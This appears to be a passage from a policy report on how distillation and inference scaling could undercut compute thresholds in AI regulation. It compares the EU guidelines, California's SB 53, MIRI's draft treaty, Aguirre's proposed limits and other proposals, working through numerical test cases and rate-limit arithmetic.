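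A cap makes better data more valuable because it limits how many tokens a model of a given size can learn from, but not how good those tokens are. MIRI describes its threshold of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble on the algorithms and data quality that exist before the agreement. MIRI expects the agreement to hold back improvements in data only to some extent. A model trained on reasoning that other models wrote after the agreement would not fit the assumption behind the threshold.

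### Moving long reasoning into the parameters

In distillation, the *teacher* may be a larger model than the *student*, or the same model given more time to reason. A student trained only on the teacher's final answers may learn to give them without the long reasoning, while one trained on the reasoning as well gets better at problems but still has to write out long reasoning itself.

The model with 50 billion parameters from the first section uses 10^15 FLOP for an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and 10^13 FLOP for a 100-token answer. Suppose the model writes a trillion tokens of reasoning, which takes 10^23 FLOP, and the developer trains a student of the same size on a tenth as much text, which takes another 3 × 10^22. If the student can then answer equally well in 100 tokens, the developer saves computation overall after about 130 million answers. A large provider would reach that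 number quickly.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 has the best-known results for students that learn the reasoning. The company fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1's help. A 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 9.3% for GPT-4o. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% after distillation, while the same base model scored 47% after reinforcement learning was applied to it directly.

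The smaller student's original training took less than 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule, and the distillation added very little. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, a thirtieth of the amount at which MIRI's draft requires a developer to report a training run. R1's training exceeded MIRI's limit, but the draft lets people keep using models made before the agreement, so strong teacher models would remain available.

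These students only partly caught up with their teacher. To surpass the best existing model, a developer needs a teacher that performs better than that model usually does, and extra inference can provide one.

### How AlphaGo Zero improved itself

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how far this can go. Ord describes its training as a loop:

1. A network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win.
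2. A search uses these numbers to explore moves and countermoves, running the network thousands of times before it settles on a move. This plays better than the network alone.
3. Two copies of the network, both with search, play 25,000 games against each other.
4. The network trains to predict which moves the search favoured and who won.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

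The search *amplifies* the network, and the training *distils* the result back into it. The network began with random parameters and learned from no human games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. The loop ran for 196 rounds according to the figures Ord cites (4.9 million games at 25,000 per round), rather than the 1,960 he calculates from them.

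After 40 days, the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. With search, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had moved much of the skill into the parameters, but far from all of it. By the Elo formula, this 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

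Go suits this method unusually well because each game has a clear winner, the program can generate as many new games as it needs, and looking ahead reliably finds better moves than the network's first guess.

### From Go to language

Ord outlines how a similar loop might work for language models. A developer starts with a strong general model such as GPT-4o and amplifies it by having it reason at length, as o1 does. The developer then trains a new model to give the resulting answers without the hidden reasoning, and repeats the process with that model. Each round might be much shorter than the gap between major pre-training runs. If the loop ran long enough, the final model could be very capable even with ordinary inference.

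He calls this a plausible path and arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, but he doesn't claim it will work. The gains might level off quickly, each round might take too long, the engineering might take years, or the loop might work only in areas like mathematics and programming. He also worries that each new model might need many more parameters to learn from the previous model's output. A cap on training compute would make this problem harder to solve, because a larger model needs more compute to train on the same text.

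Most tasks also have no exact check like the rules of Go. For an essay or a business plan, the checker is usually another model, and the student learns from any wrong answers the checker accepts. The checker in the earlier example accepts 1% of wrong answers. If 1% of a model's attempts are right, about half of the answers that checker accepts are wrong. A student that copies them faithfully is then right about 50% of the time after one round, up from 1%.

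The result of the next round depends on whether the checker's mistakes are random. If they are, the checker again accepts only 1% of the wrong answers, and the next student is right 99% of the time. If the checker always accepts the same wrong answers, it accepts all of the student's remaining errors, and more rounds don't help. In practice, accuracy could even fall, because training rewards any new wrong answer that the checker accepts.

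Returns may also fall because training can narrow the range of a model's answers, as it did in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. The next round of sampling then yields fewer new solutions. The loop also can't supply facts that none of the models has learned, such as the result of a laboratory experiment nobody has done.

### What developers have disclosed

Few companies publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, and the available figures vary widely. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its V3 model into R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to train V3. Its December 2025 report on V3.2 put post-training at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training.

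These figures combine the compute used to generate rollouts with the compute used to update the parameters, but they show that MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would matter to developers. If the chips that trained R1 ran at a fifth of their full 16-bit speed, R1's post-training took about 10^23 FLOP. A developer who wanted to do much more post-training would have a strong reason to generate the rollouts outside the official training run.

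Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that developers are running an amplify-and-distil loop by comparing the sizes of published models with the sizes that would have made the best use of their training compute. Relative to that standard, models shrank by a factor of about 0.58 a year, halving roughly every 15 months, and trained on more and more text. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and generating a lot of training data requires cheap inference. The cost of running models has also fallen sharply.

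Ruiloba Portilla calls this evidence circumstantial because he can't tell from his data whether any developer has fed the results of inference back into training. Companies that only wanted to serve customers cheaply would make the same choices. He still concludes that the preconditions are in place, and he takes this threat to training thresholds more seriously than extra inference by users.

Models can shrink only so far. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that the smallest practical size is about 30% of the compute-optimal one. Another study he cites found a size below which models can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up their capacity. A very small model might therefore generate training data with little compute, but none that helps other models learn to solve the hardest problems.

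### What the rules count

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only pre-training or also later improvements and inference.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed answer. They count the computation used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 such samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts.

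The exceptions are important for distillation. Developers don't have to count the computation used to train the teacher, train models that score outputs, generate publicly accessible synthetic data, or run failed experiments in generating data. The last exception could be hard to apply, because a developer who throws away 90% of some generated text might describe it as a failed experiment rather than as discarded samples. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

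Ord points to another gap in the EU's rules: a company could run the loop internally and release nothing. The guidelines require developers to notify the Commission before training ends if they can foresee crossing the threshold, but the duty covers models they intend to put on the European market. A training cap would apply whether or not the developer released the model.

California's SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This plausibly includes computation used to generate rollouts during reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention computation used to generate data for a separate training run.

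The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a similar gap. Generating text for a later training run changes no parameters, and the treaty's definitions of a training run and of FLOP don't mention it. The separate limit on post-training is meant for models that predate the treaty, but the definition of post-training also includes any training of a new model after its pre-training. Among the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, only MIRI's sets a strict FLOP limit on post-training.

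### One test case

To compare the rules, imagine that each enforces a cap of 10^24 FLOP per model. Model A has 50 billion parameters and has used its full allowance. It writes a trillion tokens of reasoning, and a proof checker and software tests select the best 100 billion. Model B is the same size. Its developer pre-trains it with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then trains it on the selected text.

| Computation | FLOP | Counted for B by the Commission's rule | Counted by SB 53's rule | Counted by MIRI's rule |
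|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 10^24 | no | no | no |
| Writing the trillion tokens | 10^23 | yes, unless the text is public | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Pre-training B | 9 × 10^23 | yes | yes | yes |
| Training B on the selected text | 3 × 10^22 | yes | yes | yes, with a separate limit of 10^23 |
| Total for B | | 1.03 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^23 |

Only the Commission's rule puts B over the cap, by 3%. The guidelines accept estimates that are off by up to 30%, so an inspector might not notice the excess. Even with an exact count, the developer could comply by cutting B's pre-training by about 3%. Publishing A's text would also bring the total back under the cap. The rule has so little effect because generating a trillion tokens takes only a tenth of the compute B is allowed, however much B learns from them.

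MIRI's draft relies on more than counting. B's developer would need approval for both training runs, so inspectors would see the synthetic text and could refuse permission. Both runs would also have to use approved techniques, but MIRI expects that these could include algorithms that predate the agreement, as distillation does. The draft also bans research on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but this ban may not cover a developer who only applies a known method.

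A smaller version of the plan could avoid inspection of the second training run. A developer could train B on 33 billion tokens of the selected text, many times the amount DeepSeek probably used for its students, and stay below 10^22 FLOP, where the run wouldn't have to be reported. Restrictions on the chips wouldn't necessarily stop A from writing the text either. One method in the draft is to connect chips with slow cables so that they can't train large models but can still run models, including A.

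### Counting the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a stricter rule for distillation. They recommend that regulators account for the fact that building on an earlier model can reduce the compute needed by up to about ten times. In the test case, B would then count as a model of up to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far above the cap. If regulators applied the full tenfold adjustment, a developer could use only about 10^23 FLOP to train any student model.

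Their rule for fine-tuning would miss the same case. They suggest that American regulators count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, because general performance improved measurably at about that level. Training B on the selected text uses about 3%. Some models in their examples improved on narrow tests with less than 10%. They acknowledge that the estimates of compute savings come from experiments designed for other purposes.

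A bigger problem is that a developer could repeat the loop, with each model improving on the last, while the official total stayed the same. Suppose B writes another trillion tokens and the developer trains a third model, C, from scratch on the best of them. Under the Commission's rule, C's total includes the compute B used to write the text but not the training of A or B, so it is again 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer kept training B instead, the compute would add up, because under the guidelines all later development by the same company counts as part of one model. Starting from scratch resets the count but requires another pre-training run.

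A regulator could prevent this by adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. Any student of a model at the cap would then exceed it immediately. But the regulator would have to know where the training text came from, and the Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. Outputs from older models that people had already downloaded would present the same difficulty.

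An early draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided the need to trace the text. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the draft as covering any model that could reasonably be expected to match the benchmark performance of one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Such a rule would cover a model distilled from any teacher, provided someone could predict the distilled model's performance before training it.

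## Proposals to count or cap inference

The rules on synthetic data count inference only when its output is used to train another model. The computation a model uses to answer a question falls outside every threshold examined in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). The paper compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory code for frontier AI, and found that none of them imposes obligations on inference.

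Companies already limit inference as part of their ordinary service. OpenAI, for example, restricts how many requests and tokens each customer organisation can use per minute. Ansari includes such limits among 20 tools for governments and considers them ready because large providers already run them. But they work only where a provider controls access. A customer can evade the limits by spreading a job over many accounts, and someone who has downloaded an open model can run it without any limit. Ansari also finds none of the 20 tools adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself.

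Several proposals go further. Some would limit inference directly, while others would change which models a threshold covers or how companies divide their chips.

### A limit on total compute and a limit on speed

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard limits on both training and inference. The essay, published by the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and above all superintelligence. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* gives these starting values, which governments could adjust:

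| | Total compute | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting required above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Forbidden above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The total covers all the computation behind any one output, including the model's training, so it caps training and inference together. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP could use another 10^26 on a single answer, while a model trained with 10^24 could use almost the whole 10^27.

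This limit of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times MIRI's training cap. No known model had used that much when Aguirre wrote in March 2025, and he says that a larger or smaller number may prove justified. By January 2026, the largest training runs were rapidly approaching the limit, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026).

Aguirre also wants a rate limit because he worries about AI that is too fast as well as too powerful. He argues that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human organisation. A limit on the total wouldn't prevent this, since a company with enough chips could use 10^27 FLOP in a day. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the same work takes 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, which gives people more time to notice a problem and respond. Aguirre thinks the two limits together could probably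 prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

However, the proposed rate is very high, equal to that of about 100,000 H100 chips working at full 16-bit speed. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a query of 750 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters, and that OpenAI handles some 2.5 billion prompts a day. Together, those prompts would require an average of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than a quarter of what Aguirre would allow one AI system. The estimate is low for reasoning models, which generate more text. But the gold-medal run at the programming olympiad used only about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which a system running at Aguirre's limit would complete in a second and a half.

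The limit also would not slow down a single line of reasoning. A model with 50 billion parameters that wrote 10,000 tokens per second, far faster than anyone can read, would need 10^15 FLOP/s, or one hundred-thousandth of the limit. At this level, the rule restricts how many copies can work together rather than how fast each one runs. To prevent AI from reasoning much faster than people, governments would need a far lower limit or a separate one on tokens per second.

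The reporting threshold would affect many more organisations. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100 chips, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which together cost around $5 million when he wrote. Companies would first submit well-documented estimates every quarter. Later, they would have to attach cryptographic proof of the total and the rate to every output.

*Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* define what counts towards these numbers and give an example of how governments might introduce the limits:

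1. The United States asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request also covers foreign companies that do business there or use chips made there.
2. Within about a year, companies register all training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
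4. Chips report their use directly to the agency, and the limits agreed through it become law in the member countries.

The first step affects only training. Restrictions on inference start with the second step, and only for fast clusters, so permitted models could run without a limit until then.

Aguirre acknowledges that progress will erode both limits. As chips become cheaper, a cluster of a given speed becomes easier to buy and eventually needs only a few chips. Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. He cites a study in which image recognition needed 2.5 times less compute each year for the same performance. If the same were true of the most capable AI, he writes, a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long. At that pace, 10^27 FLOP five years from now would achieve what takes nearly 10^29 today. The agency could lower the limits, but it would then have to police many more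 clusters, including smaller ones.

He also expects that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, won't stop AI from becoming capable enough to cause serious disruption. For systems below the limits, he relies on safety regulation and on strict liability, which makes developers responsible for harm even when they are not at fault. But the *Appendixes* exempt models below some compute threshold from strict liability, and set that threshold to at most a tenth of the caps. With the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s, the exemption would cover a 10^24 FLOP model that became dangerous through heavy inference.

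Splitting a task is another way around a limit on total computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes building FLOP caps into chips, acknowledges that users might divide one job into several smaller ones.

### Converting inference into training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos, writing about reporting thresholds rather than caps, would keep a single threshold and count inference toward it. Regulators would work out how much a model's inference exceeds a normal amount, convert the excess into the training compute that would have the same effect, and add that to the model's total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) supports the general idea, calling it prudent to include inference in any measure of performance because inference and training can partly replace each other.

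Pistillo and Villalobos take their conversion rates from Villalobos and Atkinson, and assume that on most tasks the gains level off at about two orders of magnitude of training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that would normally use around 10^11 FLOP for inference. The developer uses 10^15 instead. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. The model would then count as 10^26 FLOP and cross the EU's threshold of 10^25.

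But going from 10^11 to 10^15 is an increase of four orders of magnitude. This error doesn't change the conclusion, because on most tasks the gains level off after three orders of magnitude, so the extra inference is still equivalent to about two orders of magnitude more training compute. In mathematics and programming, four orders of magnitude more inference would be equivalent to roughly two and a half more of training, and the model would count as about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

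The baseline of 10^11 FLOP causes a bigger problem. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, meaning all the computation for one answer. But 10^11 is roughly the cost of a single token. They derive it from a compute-optimal model, which by the customary rule trains on 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters, training then takes:

6 × N × 20N = 120 × N^2

Setting this equal to 10^24 gives about 91 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, one token takes 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.8 × 10^14, which is already more than a thousand times the supposed normal level. Bornstein and Bedi's estimate supports this, since their 750-token query, scaled down to a model of this size, takes about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP.

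Applied literally, the rule would multiply the counted training compute of almost every chatbot by about 100. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP would reach the EU's threshold by giving ordinary answers. The example treats 10^15 FLOP as heavy use, but that would cover about 5,500 tokens, fewer than *s1* used on an average AIME problem.

Regulators could fix this by measuring the excess relative to the compute used for a typical answer, say 1,000 tokens. The 10^24 FLOP model would then cross the EU's threshold once it used about 10 to 30 times that compute, or 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. Reasoning models can easily write that much on a hard problem, so even the corrected rule would cover many models that are now below the threshold. The rule's reach would also depend heavily on the length regulators chose as typical. If they chose 10,000 tokens because reasoning models had become normal, the same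 model could write ten times as much before crossing the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos see two difficulties with their proposal. First, heavy inference is expensive, which might discourage developers from using it to avoid a threshold, though it would not deter anyone with only a few problems to solve. Second, the proposal would be hard to enforce. In mathematics and programming, inference can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute, so regulators would have to watch models far below the threshold. Hundreds of models already exceeded 10^23 FLOP when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, and even more exceeded 10^22.

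Ord objects that such a rule depends on how people use a model. This is a more serious problem for a cap than for a reporting threshold. Under a cap, a trained model that was legal while it gave short answers would become illegal when a user asked for a long one. The developer of an open model couldn't know in advance whether users would do this.

### A lower threshold for models that can use more inference

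Ord suggests that a threshold could avoid this dependence on use by covering all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also those above a lower number, such as 10^24, if post-training has enabled them to benefit from heavy inference. A regulator could then classify a model before release, regardless of how many tokens people later generate with it. Ord is lukewarm about the idea because it makes the rule more complicated and its boundaries less clear.

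One difficulty is that the second condition can easily change. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that any additional training a model needs can take very little data and compute, as it did for the small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's examples. Someone could download a base model that had not been subject to the lower threshold and add the missing training at home or in a small laboratory. Repeated sampling doesn't need this training, as Brown and colleagues showed with ordinary Llama models.

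Developers also now give most leading models some training in long reasoning, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly everyone. A regulator might do better to use it for all models, which would at least be simple.

Even then, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would miss some models that gain a lot from inference, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Lowering the threshold again would cover many more harmless models.

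### What MIRI's draft permits

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, forbids large training runs but doesn't limit how much anyone can use a finished model. Inspectors would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Running existing models is acceptable because MIRI wants people to keep the benefits of current AI. The draft does allow inspectors to restrict chips to an unspecified number of FLOP/s, but as a way to distinguish inference from training.

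If nobody has yet trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, a ban on further training may be enough, and governments can leave everyday use of AI alone. But if such a model already exists, MIRI says governments must control inference as well as training. The same applies if a model can do a large part of AI research, since it might find algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. MIRI would rather avoid controls on inference because they would need "more invasive measures".

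MIRI also acknowledges that the plan depends heavily on current methods, which need a lot of training computation to make progress. It names inference scaling as an early sign that this may be changing. MIRI thinks the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warns that delay could make it inadequate. A new method that made much better use of inference would be a major risk to the agreement.

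MIRI gives this risk as a reason to restrict research. However, the draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. The parts of the agreement that use this definition might therefore not cover a better way to sample or search, even though it could raise the capability of every model already in use.

The draft's limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities indirectly limits inference there, since 16 chips together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This is about 6,000 times below Aguirre's rate limit, but it still allows a lot of inference. At a fifth of their full speed, 16 chips could do the computation behind the gold medal at the programming olympiad in about 13 hours. In monitored facilities, much larger clusters could run permitted models around the clock.

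MIRI sets the training cap very low so that it can leave inference unrestricted, while Aguirre allows much larger models but limits their speed. If MIRI's cap turns out to be too high given good inference methods, its draft treaty has no second limit. The treaty's technical body could lower the cap, but that would not affect models that already exist.

### A minimum share for outside customers

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, would require frontier companies to use a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, to run inference for outside customers. Another 25% would go to safety research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. Companies could use only the remaining 5% or so for other research and for training more capable models. If the minimum for customers were 100%, frontier models would largely stop improving.

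Companies whose training is limited have chips left over and still want to earn money from them. Under the proposal, they can sell inference, which brings in revenue and keeps the chips away from AI research. This also restricts the amplify-and-distil loop, because a company would have to generate the training data within the share of computation it keeps for internal use.

A company could try to have outsiders do this work. A customer might use the model to generate training data and sell it back to the company, or the company might train on records of what its customers did. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Auditors with extensive internal access would check how companies used their chips, and employees who reported violations would be protected. Companies could still build up data early for later training,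 and their human researchers could still make inference more efficient.

The AI Futures Project's own main objection to a fixed share is that most of the delay would come while AI was still fairly weak, whereas the project thinks extra time is most valuable once AI can do much of its own development. It therefore also considers restricting companies' use of inference for AI research to models whose training ended at least nine months earlier. That would slow progress more at high levels of capability, but auditors would have to judge which of a model's activities count as AI research.

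A minimum share does nothing to prevent dangerous use by customers. An outside group that spent heavily on inference for one harmful problem would even help the company meet its quota. The rule would also increase the supply of inference and so probably lower its price, making it cheaper to get around a training cap by using more inference. The proposal suits people who mainly fear what AI companies do with their own models, and it aims to slow frontier development rather than to hold permitted models below a fixed level of capability.

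### Yearly allowances and tests without a limit

Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce the computation used in running AI, in the hope of lowering emissions and helping academics and smaller companies compete. They propose cap-and-trade, which several countries use for pollution. A regulator would give each company an allowance for the year. Companies that need less could sell the rest, and companies that exceed their allowance would face harsh penalties.

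The regulator could set each company's allowance by multiplying its past use by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9, a company that used 10^27 FLOP in one year would receive 9 × 10^26 FLOP for the next. The regulator could instead reward efficiency by setting a standard for how much computation each unit of output should take.

An allowance has a serious weakness as a safety measure because it limits the total computation a company uses in a year but not what it uses on any one problem. A company could give millions of customers shorter answers and use the savings for a single huge search. The system also encourages companies to get better results from each FLOP, which is good for the environment but weakens any cap on capability that counts FLOP. A tax on computation or on tokens, which Bornstein and Bedi also discuss, has a similar problem, because a group with one important question can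 pay it.

*The Inference Gap* proposes testing models at large inference budgets and keeping records of their reasoning in regulated uses, but it doesn't propose a limit on inference. The records are meant to help with auditing when companies hide a model's reasoning, though the paper acknowledges that even visible reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. If the tests showed that a permitted model becomes dangerous at a large budget, regulators would still need some power to restrict the model or its use.

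### One model under every proposal

The proposals are easier to compare using Ord's example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the model has 50 billion parameters and someone uses 10^18 FLOP of inference on one answer, which is 10,000 times the ordinary amount.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Treatment of this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, total limit | Training and inference behind one output | Allowed, with a total 1,000 times below the limit |
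| Aguirre, rate limit | Speed of an AI system | Allowed, and takes at least a hundredth of a second |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Models, according to how much inference they use | Allowed, but the model counts as about 10^26 FLOP and has extra duties |
| Ord, lower threshold | Models, according to how developers trained them | Allowed, with extra duties if the model is just above the line |
| MIRI's draft | Training, and large clusters of chips | Allowed |
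| AI Futures Project, minimum share | How a company divides its chips | Allowed, and counts towards the minimum if a customer asks for it |
| Bornstein and Bedi | A company's computation over a year | Allowed if the company has enough allowance |
| *The Inference Gap* | No fixed quantity of inference | Allowed, but tests should include large budgets |

None of the proposals forbids the answer. Aguirre's limits come closest in form, but his numbers are far too high to affect it.

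Lowering the rate limit would not help much. If the limit allows a system to produce an ordinary answer in ten seconds, the system can use 10,000 times as much computation in about 28 hours. A limit strict enough to stretch this to a year would make every ordinary answer take nearly an hour. So a rate limit can slow down a very large collection of AI systems, and may be useful against a sudden runaway, but it can't stop a patient user from applying that much computation to one important problem.

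Lowering the cap on total compute would not stop the answer either, as long as the total includes training. The answer takes 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the 10^24 FLOP used to train the model, so any cap high enough to allow the model also allows almost any answer from it. To stop the answer, governments would need a separate cap on inference, set below 10^18 FLOP for this model, and none of these proposals includes one.

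A budget cap low enough to block the amplified answer in Ord's example would also block long programming tasks, unless regulators made exceptions for particular uses. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the usual budget for software tasks was as high as 16 million tokens. A model with 50 billion parameters would use about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP to generate that many tokens, more than in Ord's example.

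## What an inference limit would have to count

A law that limits inference has to specify what quantity it limits and whose computation counts toward it. It could limit the speed of computation, the amount used per task, or the combined speed of an operator's chips. Each choice would allow some computation that another would prohibit. Deciding which computations to count together is even harder, because one model may serve millions of unrelated users while a thousand copies of it work on a single problem.

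### Rate, budget and capacity

An inference rate cap limits how many FLOP per second a system may perform while it runs. An inference budget cap limits the total FLOP for one answer or task. A capacity ceiling limits the combined speed of all the chips one operator controls, whatever they are doing.

To show how these differ using made-up numbers, a rate cap might be 10^18 FLOP/s per system, a budget cap 10^20 FLOP per task, and a capacity ceiling 10^19 FLOP/s per operator.

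| Use | Rate cap | Budget cap | Capacity ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system works on one problem for a year at 10^17 FLOP/s | Allows it | Forbids it (3 × 10^24 FLOP) | Allows it |
| One system works on one problem for ten seconds at 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s | Forbids it | Allows it (5 × 10^19 FLOP) | Allows it |
| A company gives short answers to millions of separate users, with 10^20 FLOP/s of chips | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |

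A rate cap limits how fast a system can compute but not its total computation, because running at half the rate for twice as long gives the same total. A budget cap limits that total but lets the system finish as fast as its chips allow. A capacity ceiling limits both, but very loosely. An operator with 10^19 FLOP/s can perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and could use all of it on one task.

Capacity seems the easiest quantity to define because an inspector can count chips, but the law would still have to specify whom each chip counts against. Cloud companies own chips that their customers rent. If the law counts those chips against the owner, it limits the size of cloud companies but does little to limit any one customer. If it counts them against the customer, the customer may be able to avoid the limit by renting from several companies. The law also has to list which chips count. *How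 to Catch a GPU* considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could be used to break an agreement. Those cards matter for inference because a small model such as gpt-oss-20b can run on a single one.

### What 10^20 FLOP/s allows

The rate limit that Aguirre proposes, 10^20 FLOP/s, equals the full 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Take a model with 200 billion active parameters, which needs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. At the limit, it could produce:

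10^20 / (4 × 10^11) = 2.5 × 10^8 tokens per second

Five million copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens per second, would together write 14.8 trillion tokens in about 16 hours. DeepSeek used that amount of text to train V3. Ord cites an estimate by Amodei that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. On tasks that the model can do, even the lower figure means that five million copies would do as much in a day as 50 million people working around the clock.

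The limit also doesn't restrict how many such systems exist. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If these chips were as fast as an H100 on average, they could run about 200 systems at the limit.

Chips generate text well below their full speed because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. At a fifth of full speed, 100,000 H100s would run one million copies of the example model rather than five million. A law therefore has to specify whether it counts the operations chips perform or the operations they could perform at full speed. The second is easier to check, but in this example it makes the limit five times stricter.

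### Comparing the limit with a human brain

Some people may hope to set a limit in FLOP/s at the level of the human brain. Joe Carlsmith estimated that level in a study for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic foundation, after consulting more than 30 experts. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* summarises his conclusions. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%.

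The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the signals between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 connections, and he estimates that each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method scales up computer models of the retina to the whole brain and gives 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the retina model. Carlsmith stresses that the science is far from settled.

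| If matching one brain takes | A system at 10^20 FLOP/s could run |
|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10 million of them |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 100,000 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 1,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | One, at a tenth of normal speed |

A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is probably far too high to keep a system's computing power below that of one person. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a human-level limit would be about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about what one H100 provides.

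Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computation that would be enough to match the human brain, which may be much more than the minimum. His estimate therefore doesn't show that a system below 10^15 FLOP/s would be less capable than a person. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need fewer.

A rate cap also has a more basic limitation that a better estimate of the brain would not fix, because a computer with enough memory can run the same program more slowly. Suppose a program needs 10^15 FLOP/s to keep pace with a human expert. On a system limited to 10^13 FLOP/s, it would take 100 days to do what the expert does in one, and would reach the same answer. A low enough rate cap could therefore keep AI slower than people, but not less capable.

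Existing models fit the comparison badly. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the example model could write 2,500 tokens per second, far more than any person, and still fail at tasks most people find easy. Carlsmith warns that having the hardware doesn't mean having the software, and that training a system takes much more computation than running it. Under a training cap, the computation needed for training remains an obstacle to new models, but not to using models that have already been trained.

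### Aguirre's definitions

To apply a rate or budget cap, a regulator has to decide which computations belong to the same system or task. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* contain a detailed attempt, with three main definitions:

- The *compute causal graph* of an output contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different.
- *Output compute* is all the computation in that graph, including the training of every model involved.
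- The *inference compute rate* is the computation used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time between the two outputs.

The graph extends back through any material that an AI produced and stops where a person has significantly changed it. Aguirre would assume that an earlier computation affected the output unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise.

Aguirre's definition handles distillation better than the rules in force. In the earlier test case, where model B learned from model A's reasoning, B's total was 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP under the European Commission's rule. Aguirre's definition adds the training of A, which brings B's total to about 2 × 10^24. A third model trained on B's text would come to about 3 × 10^24, so a developer could not reset the count by distilling into a new model.

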